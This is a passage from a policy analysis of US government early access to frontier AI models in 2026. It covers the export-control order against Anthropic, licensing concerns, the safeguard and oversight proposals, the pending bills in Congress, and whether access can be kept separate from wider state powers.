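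The White House again said that it approves nothing and that companies decide. CNBC's evidence is weak because its sources are anonymous and the government's public description of Gold Eagle concerns software flaws, not access to models. But Kessler had said something similar on the record. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

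### The case that this is licensing

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a series of steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Officials now influence what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Conner's evidence is the order to Anthropic, OpenAI's agreement two weeks later and the reported green light. Conner thinks the government never had to threaten OpenAI because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic.

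An administration official gave this argument some support in June, telling Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration to make sure the government's own security systems were ready.

Conner mainly worries that a president could abuse secret rules. The president could give a new model to the Republican Party's national committee before an election and withhold it from the Democrats, or delay a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

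The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects mainly to how officials made the decisions. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, he calls opaque, case-by-case choices by the White House "maximally" the wrong approach, partly because officials can use them as leverage in unrelated disputes. He had cautiously welcomed the June order three weeks earlier and still thinks the underlying danger is real. He thinks the order did not cause the ad hoc decisions, because the White House would have stepped in anyway.

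Dean Ball makes a related point in *Leviathan Waking* (2026), which imagines a United States with a large drug industry but no drug regulator, where some officials boast that they will never license drugs. One day a drug company comes forward with a warning. Such a government would have few tests, staff or rules ready, and would have to invent a procedure while everyone waited for the drug.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suspect that when decisions are improvised, getting a model past the White House depends at least as much on good relations as on safety. Anthropic's talks reportedly became friendlier after its co-founder Tom Brown replaced Amodei in the meetings, but the company was also building its new filter at the time, so it is unclear which mattered more. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that a developer which finds a dangerous biological ability in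 its next model might now hesitate to tell the government, which would damage early access.

### The case for what the government did

The administration's supporters first point out that several large companies had phoned to warn about a model that could be among the best in the world at finding flaws, and that the NSA had looked at the evidence. The government also asked OpenAI for restraint once OpenAI had a model with what a source called "Mythos-like" capability. This makes it harder to argue that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, though a request is much gentler than an order with criminal penalties. The blog essay *Fables* reads the GPT-5.6 preview as a sign that the administration was starting to take the risk seriously, but notes that the June order had not called for approval of each customer.

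The delays were short, too. Mowshowitz thinks the first few weeks of a review add little delay, because developers have other work to do before a launch. If American models are about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, a two-month wait still leaves a seven-month lead. The wait also delays only the release, so OpenAI could continue developing its next model. This argument works better for GPT-5.6 than for Fable 5, which people were already using when it became unavailable.

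Supporters can also point to the companies' consent. OpenAI accepted the limited preview, and in August the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the new framework, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei had written in June that the government should have the power to block a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably risky. But he had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic wanted any such power to rest on a clear and fair process set by law. Kessler's remark makes it hard to see the other companies' agreement as completely voluntary.

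The legal argument for the order to Anthropic is credible but untested. It doesn't apply to OpenAI, and nobody has cited a law that required the company to limit its launch.

The term "de facto licensing" understates Anthropic's position. Between 12 and 30 June, the company legally needed a licence to offer either model to foreigners, and because it could not tell which users were foreign, in practice it needed one to offer them to anyone. In July the White House claimed that no permission was required, which was legally accurate for OpenAI. Whether it was also true in practice is unknown, because OpenAI never tried launching without permission. But OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it did, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description of its position between 26 June and 9 July.

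### What allies lost overnight

The order treated foreign users much the same, whether they were a bank in London or a military intelligence service in Moscow. Foreign organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access on a Friday night, as did foreign employees of American companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that all the organisations that regained access on 26 June were American. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its international partners could regain access.

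Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the cutoff to the aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people elsewhere. European governments and customers began to look for alternatives to American technology, and some of the distrust has lasted. Kerry thinks the order to Anthropic similarly treated allies as adversaries.

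It also undercut the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Ball argues that the government's willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from all foreign use shows that the strategy behind the export programme no longer matters to decision makers. A German hospital group, for example, would find it much harder to plan for a supplier that may have to disconnect it within hours than for high prices or slow delivery.

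Countries can protect themselves by building their own models or by using open-weight ones, which no foreign government can switch off. According to Kerry, 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. Many must have begun before June, so the figure shows an existing trend that the cutoff may have strengthened. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicts that countries worried about American control will probably turn to Chinese models.

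On 17 July Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a better alternative to American models than those available before. CNBC described it as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had supported the order to Anthropic, now warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down." But the joint test by CAISI and UK AISI showed that Kimi K3 was a weaker substitute for computer security work. An ally that wanted the strongest tool for finding flaws in its power grid still needed an American company, which might need the US government's permission to provide it.

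### Releases since July

There is no public sign that the Commerce Department has sent another AI developer an order like the one of 12 June. By September OpenAI had released Astra despite the model's top rating for hacking risk, so a high rating does not by itself prevent a release. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials set conditions for the release.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5.1 looks more like a repeat of June, because selected American organisations again got access first while UK AISI waited. Published accounts describe this as Anthropic's decision and mention no government request. But the company had already been through one dispute over foreign users and may have wanted to avoid another.

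## What safeguards have been proposed to keep access limited?

Most of the proposals published since June 2026 accept that outsiders should examine frontier models. They differ over what testers may do with a model, who should do the testing, and what happens when a developer and an official disagree about the result. Several authors have a stake in the outcome, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to follow any rules Congress passes.

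### Limits on what testers may do

An agency that gets a model or a confidential report for one purpose can easily find another use for it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a plan for an early warning system for AI, lists four protections against this kind of state abuse. Purpose limitation forbids an agency to use what it obtained for safety for any other purpose. Data minimisation stops it from collecting more than it needs for that purpose. Oversight boards check that the agency follows these rules, and a sunset clause ends its power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it.

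The plan applies these protections to the reports that developers would file, but they would also suit access to the models. Under them, NSA staff who received a model for testing could not use it against a foreign network. The protections would be hard to enforce, because a breach would probably happen inside a classified programme, where neither the developer nor a court could see it. The White House framework reportedly already requires access logs, but these help only if someone outside the agency reads them.

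The purpose of access can also expand over time. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials could start by asking a developer to show that its model won't help build cyber weapons. Under a later administration, they might ask it to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". The institute opposes approval powers for that reason and thinks voluntary arrangements are enough.

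*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned plan from November, would put federal examiners inside AI companies but try to prevent this drift by confining them to national security, "not content moderation or business decisions". On paper, that would rule out the institute's example. But national security is a broad category. The Pentagon cited it when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department cited it when it cut off foreign users, so this wording would have excluded neither action.

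Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) addresses a different danger, that the tester loses control of the model. It would require anyone who gets a reduced-safeguard version, or other early access that could be misused, to protect it in proportion to the damage it could do. But UK AISI had judged its own arrangements acceptable before the July incident, so someone other than the tester probably needs to judge whether the protection is adequate.

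RUSI has called for shared standards on access. These could define, for example, what the EU's code means by "appropriate access", and a small testing body would no longer have to bargain alone with each company. RUSI is British, and Britain has an obvious interest in a standard that American companies would follow everywhere. However, a shared minimum could become the usual amount of access, and UK AISI has often received more than such a standard would probably require.

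### Outside assessors and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, would keep the June order but amend it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors to provide an outside check on the NSA's director. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term agreements. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

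The federation's other change would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function. A regional electricity company could then check for itself whether it qualified, and a rival could ask why a less important company had been admitted first.

An extra assessor takes time and money, but the federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It also points out that they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But their agreements restrict outside work, so they depend heavily on the government. The Pentagon would be choosing the assessors while it fought Anthropic in court. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the centres on the federation's list, helped build the platform for Gold Eagle. The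 assessors would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but less so to tell the Pentagon that it was treating a company unfairly.

### Checking the company instead of the model

Dean Ball would take the government out of testing altogether. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises an essay Ball wrote after officials limited GPT-5.6. He complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared. Any threshold for models also goes out of date quickly, since developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same ability.

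Ball therefore wants Congress to turn state laws on safety frameworks into federal law. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces risks. Private auditors would check whether each company follows its framework and how it governs the use of AI to build better AI. The government would only certify the auditors, much as states license accountants. Officials would not get access to models or approve their release.

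Ball was about to join OpenAI when the essay appeared, though he says the views are his own. Paul Roetzer, a podcast host who runs SmarterX, doubts that enough auditors exist. By his generous estimate, the United States has about 500 top-tier AI researchers, and AI companies pay them enormous sums to build models.

A more serious problem is that a company can pass such an audit by writing an undemanding framework and following it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and independent audits to be compulsory. A week earlier, ARI had asked the White House to publish its own framework, so ARI distrusts both secret government rules and rules that companies write for themselves.

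### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Some outside evaluators already have deeper access than most government testers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

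In November OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and, again, METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A warning delayed until a month after launch comes too late for customers who have already connected the model to their systems.

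These arrangements allow deep access without involving the state. METR has no intelligence agency that might want to keep a flaw secret, or military that might want to use the model. A government could read the evaluator's report without handling the model. The government would still need its own testers for some questions, because a private evaluator can't normally use classified knowledge of weapons or military networks.

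Banks must accept their examiners, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement, so an evaluator that depends on access has a reason to soften its criticism. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the Democratic senator Adam Schiff calls independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions but wants a law that makes every company accept them. Even without such a law, the White House's SI Force told frontier developers in early December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

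The unsigned November plan would instead use federal staff, who would have full access to a company's buildings and models during model development. They would work from a published hazard scale modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards. Each level would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would list the safeguards a developer needs. NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would have six months to write the scale.

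A public scale would answer one of the main complaints about the June order, since developers could look up what officials expect. However, nuclear regulators can weigh uranium, whereas Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that experts have no agreed method for measuring loss of control. SmarterX suggests that a safety standard written today could be obsolete in two or three months. If so, parts of the scale would be out of date when it was published. The plan also contains no procedure for a company that thinks an examiner is wrong, a strange omission when the government would be permanently present inside a private firm.

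### A compulsory test that nobody can fail

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would make testing compulsory but leave the release decision with the developer. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models for severe risks before release, and private auditors would check large developers once a year. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

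The deadline guards against officials delaying a model by never finishing the test. But Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the rule's strength depends on CAISI's staffing. *Check Before Launch*, from Third Way, a centre-left think tank that wants compulsory vetting, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. That is about $3 million a year for each of the roughly five frontier developers Khan counts, even if CAISI tested nothing else. A developer might also answer questions slowly so that the deadline passes before CAISI finishes testing.

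OpenAI would also gain from the blueprint because the federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while CAISI's tests and the auditing profession would take years to build. In the meantime, developers might face hardly any working rules.

By September OpenAI was asking Congress for further measures, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". A gate could mean that a test has to take place, as in June, or that the model has to pass it. A requirement to pass could delay a developer's launch even after the test was finished.

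### What Anthropic would let the government block

Anthropic's framework, published two days before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, would allow the government to stop some releases. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law passing, each company would need an independent evaluator with access to its best models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review and could criticise the company freely in it, but could not include confidential information.

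In the tightest version, a government agency could act only on four grounds:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

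The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. Khan compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. Both provide for restricting unsafe products, but an aircraft maker needs a certificate before it sells a new design, whereas Anthropic's plan requires no permission before release.

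Anthropic proposes several limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine. One would require the agency to sue rather than impose a penalty itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act immediately, but its measure would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another limit would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. A further option would require it to treat equally capable models alike and would give developers quick access to a judge.

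Under these rules, the NSA's alarm at Amazon's findings would not have been enough for the Commerce Secretary to cut off Fable 5. The government would have needed an evaluator's finding or one of the other grounds, and then had to go to court. The ban on using the agency's own judgement is the weakest part of the plan. If classified tests showed that a model could disable a power grid, but an evaluator who had never seen those tests found nothing wrong, the agency would have to leave the model on sale. Anthropic suggests that a government body could eventually do the evaluator's job, which would close this gap but give the state back much of the discretion that the rule removes.

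Anthropic has a stake in its own proposal. It already publishes many of the documents the framework would require, so rivals would have to do more to comply. It was also in court with the Pentagon, and the framework would forbid officials to disadvantage a developer for reasons unrelated to how its models perform. Other provisions go against the company's interests. Stronger state laws would stay in force unless Congress matched them, and companies would get no immunity from lawsuits for complying.

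### A temporary power, with conditions

A president could get around all of Anthropic's limits by using an older law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Adam Conner's proposal for the Center for American Progress deals with this most directly. Congress would let the president restrict a model for a limited time. Every restriction would have to be disclosed and could be challenged in court, and Congress might also be able to override it. These conditions would cover open-weight models too, and would apply whichever law the president used. The centre is close to the Democratic Party and highly critical of President Trump, but Conner would put the same conditions on any president.

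Court review can be too slow to check a short restriction, which can do its damage or serve its purpose before a judge considers the case. The government lifted its order to Anthropic only a week after Legion LegalTech sued.

Congress would also find it hard to override a restriction. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, it has generally been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Opponents of the restriction would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. An expiry date avoids this difficulty because the restriction ends if nobody acts.

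The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of government vetting, argues that even a system approved by Congress would need to give public reasons for each restriction and let companies and scientists criticise and appeal it. Public reasons would have helped in June, when outside experts doubted that Amazon's findings justified the order. But attackers might also have learned from a full explanation how to get past Fable's filters while the filters were still broken.

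### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the following bills by early December 2026. Its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must start again.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three main proposals. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It set national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on keeping models inside their test environments, in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. He also wanted a committee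 to take up the bill in September.

Trahan has since rewritten the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It would have independent organisations test models and let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous ones. But Hashim and colleagues note that the bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Without a fixed standard, a regulator that can block models has a lot of room to favour one company over another.

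Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on independent testing organisations, but it would require developers to get government approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. A licensing law would at least give a rejected developer a formal decision to challenge, but it would also make permanent, for every advanced model, a power that officials have so far used openly only once.

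The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which goes far beyond early access. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises "due process" and describes the emergency power as targeted at serious and immediate danger.

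The act's timetable weakens that promise. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the department that cut off Fable 5 would have a clearer power to halt models but few of the standards meant to guide its use.

Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating a separate bill, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Their September draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The three bills above would all leave stronger state laws in place, so the chambers would have much to settle. Stiffler (2026), in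 *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, reports that Cantwell published six principles of her own in October, including compulsory standards and continuous independent testing. Conner also mentions an AI Kill Switch Act, which he regards, like the original FRONTIER Act, as an early attempt to address some of these problems.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who tests | Who decides on release | What a developer can do if it disagrees |
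| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federation of American Scientists | Agencies, with research centres as outside assessors | The developer | Decline to take part; the June order gives it no right of appeal |
| Ball | Certified private auditors, who check the company | The developer | Little to contest, because officials do not rule on models |
| Evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Organisations the company has chosen | The developer | Redact confidential material or end the arrangement |
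| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI, plus a yearly private audit | The developer | Release the model anyway |
| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator, later perhaps a government body | The developer, unless the agency or a court steps in on listed grounds | Go to court by a fast route |
| Center for American Progress | Left open | The developer, unless the president imposes a temporary restriction | Go to court or ask Congress to override |
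| November framework | Federal examiners inside the company | Left open | Nothing specified |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The developer, unless the regulator blocks the model | Challenge the decision in court under ordinary law |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, through a licence | Challenge a refusal in court under ordinary law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks the model | "Due process", according to its sponsors |

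A right to go to court helps a company only when the government has made a formal decision. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, they issued no order, so the company would have had no decision to challenge in court. Conner's disclosure rule would cover such a request only if Congress counted it as a restriction.

The proposals also cover the power to block a model in much more detail than what officials may do with a model they are temporarily given to test. For instance, Anthropic's framework specifies precisely when an agency can go to court, but it has no rule to stop a government tester from later using the model to spy.

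## Can early access be kept separate from wider state powers?

Early access can work without wider state powers. It is less certain that the two will stay separate, and that depends on what "separate" means. They are separate in principle if a government could test and use a model without having authority over how others use it. They are separate in law if rules stop officials from turning access into control, and in practice if a developer can refuse access, or release a model that officials dislike, without officials punishing the developer in some other way.

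### The argument for separation

The argument has four premises:

1. To find and fix flaws, a government needs a model, skilled staff and time, but no authority over other users.
2. Access can rest on its own legal basis and end on a fixed date.
3. Testing bodies have done useful work without a veto.
4. Officials who know what a model can do have less reason to act in haste.

If all four are true, a government can get the security benefits of early access without the wider powers, and may be less tempted to use any it already has.

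Private defenders repaired Firefox and PHP without authority over anyone, which is good evidence that repairing software doesn't require such authority. Getting enough time for repairs is more complicated, because defenders have a head start only while someone holds back the model's release. If the developer is in a hurry, officials can ask for another month for patching but can't require it.

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), published a month before the June order, contains the most detailed plan for access on a separate legal footing. It proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model endangered important systems, it would tell CISA. If CISA's director then decided that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, election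 offices and others check and protect their networks. No step would let an official decide who could buy the model.

Ball and Frazier thought the plan needed no new law, but doubted that a president could make such a review compulsory. In their reading, not even the Defense Production Act clearly lets the government force a company to hand over a model for testing.

A fixed end date is possible too, but under the June order officials and developers would have to agree on it themselves.

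The record of CAISI and UK AISI supports the claim that testers can work without a veto. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for leading American developers. But those developers had chosen to cooperate, so their experience is weak evidence of how testing would work with reluctant ones. A testing body's independence is also fragile when it has no basis in statute. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, although it published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July.

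The claim about haste has the weakest support. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that the better informed a government is, the less heavy-handed it will need to be in an emergency. But the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 after US government testers had already tried to break its safeguards. According to Quartz (2026), no tester had found a universal jailbreak before the launch.

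Officials may have lacked a way to interpret what they knew. A source told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026) that an agreed scale for jailbreak severity might have made the export controls unnecessary. Developing such a scale takes staff and money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of the administration's AI plan, more than five times its budget.

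Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, officials who had seen GPT-5.6 in advance made only a request and accepted a short delay. This case fits the premise better, but OpenAI's willingness to wait may explain the gentler treatment just as well.

### When the tester is also a customer

A company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse its requests. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal contracts can compel companies to take part in model testing, even though the June order disclaims compulsion. An agency could require bidders to take part, or give a higher score to those that did. The higher score would be less visible because taking part would remain formally optional, but a company that kept losing contracts to its rivals would soon understand that it needed to take part to compete.

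The pressure could also reach developers that never deal with the government. Suppose a software firm builds a model into a product for a federal agency. The firm has to promise that its product meets the agency's conditions, so it asks the model's developer for the same promise. The Energy Department already has such a clause about political bias in AI, and it applies to subcontractors at every level. A company that breaks it can lose the contract.

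Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition for selling cloud services to them, and only later got a basis in statute. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly warned clients that a voluntary framework with many participants tends to become the expected standard.

Tillipman wrote in June, before the early-access framework existed, so this was a forecast. Supporters of separation can also reply that the government's power as a customer is much older than early access. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, and ending all model testing would not have prevented it. Developers also have reasons to agree to tests. Ball and Frazier point out that no company wants to read that it skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks.

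A condition for federal contracts is weaker than a licence, except for a developer whose other customers also work for the government. A cloud company without FedRAMP approval, for example, cannot easily sell to federal agencies, but it can sell to everyone else.

None of this rules out separation in principle, but it makes separation hard to observe in practice, because a company that agrees willingly will probably announce the agreement in the same way as one that agrees out of fear.

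### From a label to a licence

The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models determines which models the government asks to see. A later president or Congress could use the same threshold to determine which models need permission. Officials would already have done the difficult work of choosing, in secret, which models to cover. Tillipman calls the "covered" designation a risk label rather than a seal of approval, and expects buyers to react to it even if no law requires them to.

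The James Madison Institute cites China as a warning. By its account, Chinese regulators introduced their algorithm registry and safety reviews as a light requirement for products already in use. They then turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and agreed with "core socialist values".

The comparison is loose, because a Chinese company is unlikely to persuade a court to overrule the regulator. American officials would need a new law or a broad reading of an old one, and a developer could challenge either in court. More importantly, officials don't need the label to restrict a model. The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seven weeks before the classified test was due. Anyone drafting a licensing law could also write a new threshold fairly quickly.

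The threshold is more worrying if officials can change it on their own, though Winter and Bullock explain why they might have to. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want an agency to define frontier models and update the definition regularly so that the rules don't go out of date. But the agency could also use this power to cover models that lawmakers never meant to include. That would weaken the legal separation between early access and wider state powers, a risk lawmakers could reduce by stating what the threshold may be used for.

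### Who gets an advantage

Whoever chooses the first recipients of a powerful model gives them an advantage over everyone else. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June order does not limit how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves. The government and a developer could in theory agree never to offer it to the public. Large developers might welcome this because official partnership would make them look responsible and exclude smaller competitors. One law firm has already advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being selected.

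The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that if developers cannot release their best models until officials approve the list of partners, the government has authority over distribution without any legislation. However, the White House denies that it approves partners.

A developer choosing alone hands out advantages as well, as Anthropic did when it named JPMorganChase as a partner in April.

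But a government can test a model without choosing who else gets it. Under Ball and Frazier's plan, CAISI would test and CISA would offer help widely, without handing out the model. The objection is therefore a good reason to oppose the part of the June order on trusted partners, but not early access in general.

### Demands that grow

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects early access to change what officials want. In *Locked Down*, he argues that the main effect of the June order is to give the government an option to intervene. Once the NSA sees models first and has four weeks to think about them, he predicts, officials "will realise they could act". They would not need to ban anything, because they could delay a launch by running the tests slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday.

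This is the opposite of Winter and Bullock's prediction that information makes governments gentler, though both could be right. Officials who understand a model well might intervene more often because they find more to worry about, but do less damage each time.

Leicht also describes how restrictions could build up. The government overreaches, critics force it to retreat, and part of the restriction remains. Different officials then repeat the pattern over theft, jailbreaks and copying by foreign rivals. RUSI sees a related change, in which decisions about who may use frontier models move from open politics into national security.

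Some evidence is consistent with early access expanding over time. CAISI's predecessor had agreements with two developers in 2024, CAISI had agreements with five by May 2026, and by August the NSA wanted access to every model. But the government has also scaled back some demands. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers regularly report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimated the burden at roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies. The department abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's order. The final June order also shortened the draft's 90-day period to 30 days.

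Expanding early access is not always a sign of abuse. A model that can break into a company's network deserves more testing than one that can't. More thorough testing leaves release decisions with the developer, but a new power to delay a launch shifts them to the government. An expiry date would force officials to justify both the testing and the power again, but it would not prevent the slow phone call that Leicht has in mind.

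### What access alone cannot stop

Some people object that separation leaves the government with too little power. Winter and Bullock say that in April a company could probably have released a model as capable as Mythos to everyone without warning or breaking any law. They doubt that a voluntary standard would restrain every developer when billions of dollars are at stake.

Early access gives some protection against such a release when the danger is to computer systems. Officials who find a flaw in a hospital's software can have it patched even if the developer releases the model. But if they find that a model can help someone make a biological virus, the warning is useful mainly if somebody can delay the release, because a vaccine takes far longer than 30 days to develop and distribute.

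Supporters of separation can accept this and still argue for giving a different office the authority to stop a release, under its own statute and subject to court review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power of roughly this kind.

The two offices could not be completely separate, however. The one that can stop a release has to learn about alarming test results, or its power is useless. Once developers know that testers share these results, they may become more guarded with them, as they already are with the EU AI Office. A law could limit this problem by letting testers pass on only findings of severe danger, not ordinary bugs or trade secrets. But when nobody can patch a danger, a government that wants to protect the public has to let testers report it to the office that can stop the release.

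### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy for governments that do not yet know how much control they will need. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
- Their military importance will make some government oversight unavoidable.
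- A government needs years to build the institutions for that oversight.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare for it on a very large scale. Companies would have to report to the government on their models and publish the information that is less sensitive. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would pay for testing, help companies protect their model weights, and hire more experts than they currently need, perhaps including a reserve for emergencies. Some rules could take effect only after a stated event. The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on it, as long as it did not slow innovation.

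They consider the objection that a regulator given strong powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that deliberately keeping regulators weak is short-sighted, and that elected officials should oversee them. They also take seriously the danger that a government could use its control of AI to entrench itself, so they do not recommend expanding emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic looked like abuse to them, but they concede that a government might need to take exactly the same steps in a real emergency.

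Under this strategy, a government would gather information now and decide later whether to regulate. The two steps are still connected, because the government gathers the information so that it can regulate well. A summary from the institute, LawAI, includes "legal authorities" among the things to build quickly. In August, LawAI's head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reports and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

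A government that followed this advice would have the staff, tests and dormant rules ready, and would need only a decision to use them. Requiring that decision is a meaningful barrier if Congress has to make it, but a weak one if the president can. Winter and Bullock rely on the White House as well as Congress to restrain overzealous agencies. But two months after they published their essay in April, senior White House officials and a cabinet secretary were behind the intervention that critics called overreach.

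### Bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's resident evaluators to bank examiners, and the comparison is also useful for government testers. Federal examiners have inspected national banks in the United States since the 1860s, and those assigned to the largest banks have often worked inside them. Although examiners see loans, accounts and internal reports that the public never does, private owners still run the banks after more than 150 years of inspections.

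The government has always had some control over national banks as well as access to them, though, because each bank needs a government charter, which is a kind of licence. Congress later gave regulators more precise powers. In 1966 it let them order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and it later added fines. In 1991, after many savings banks had collapsed, it required regulators to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels. These powers grew a great deal, but through legislation, and a bank can contest a formal order before a judge.

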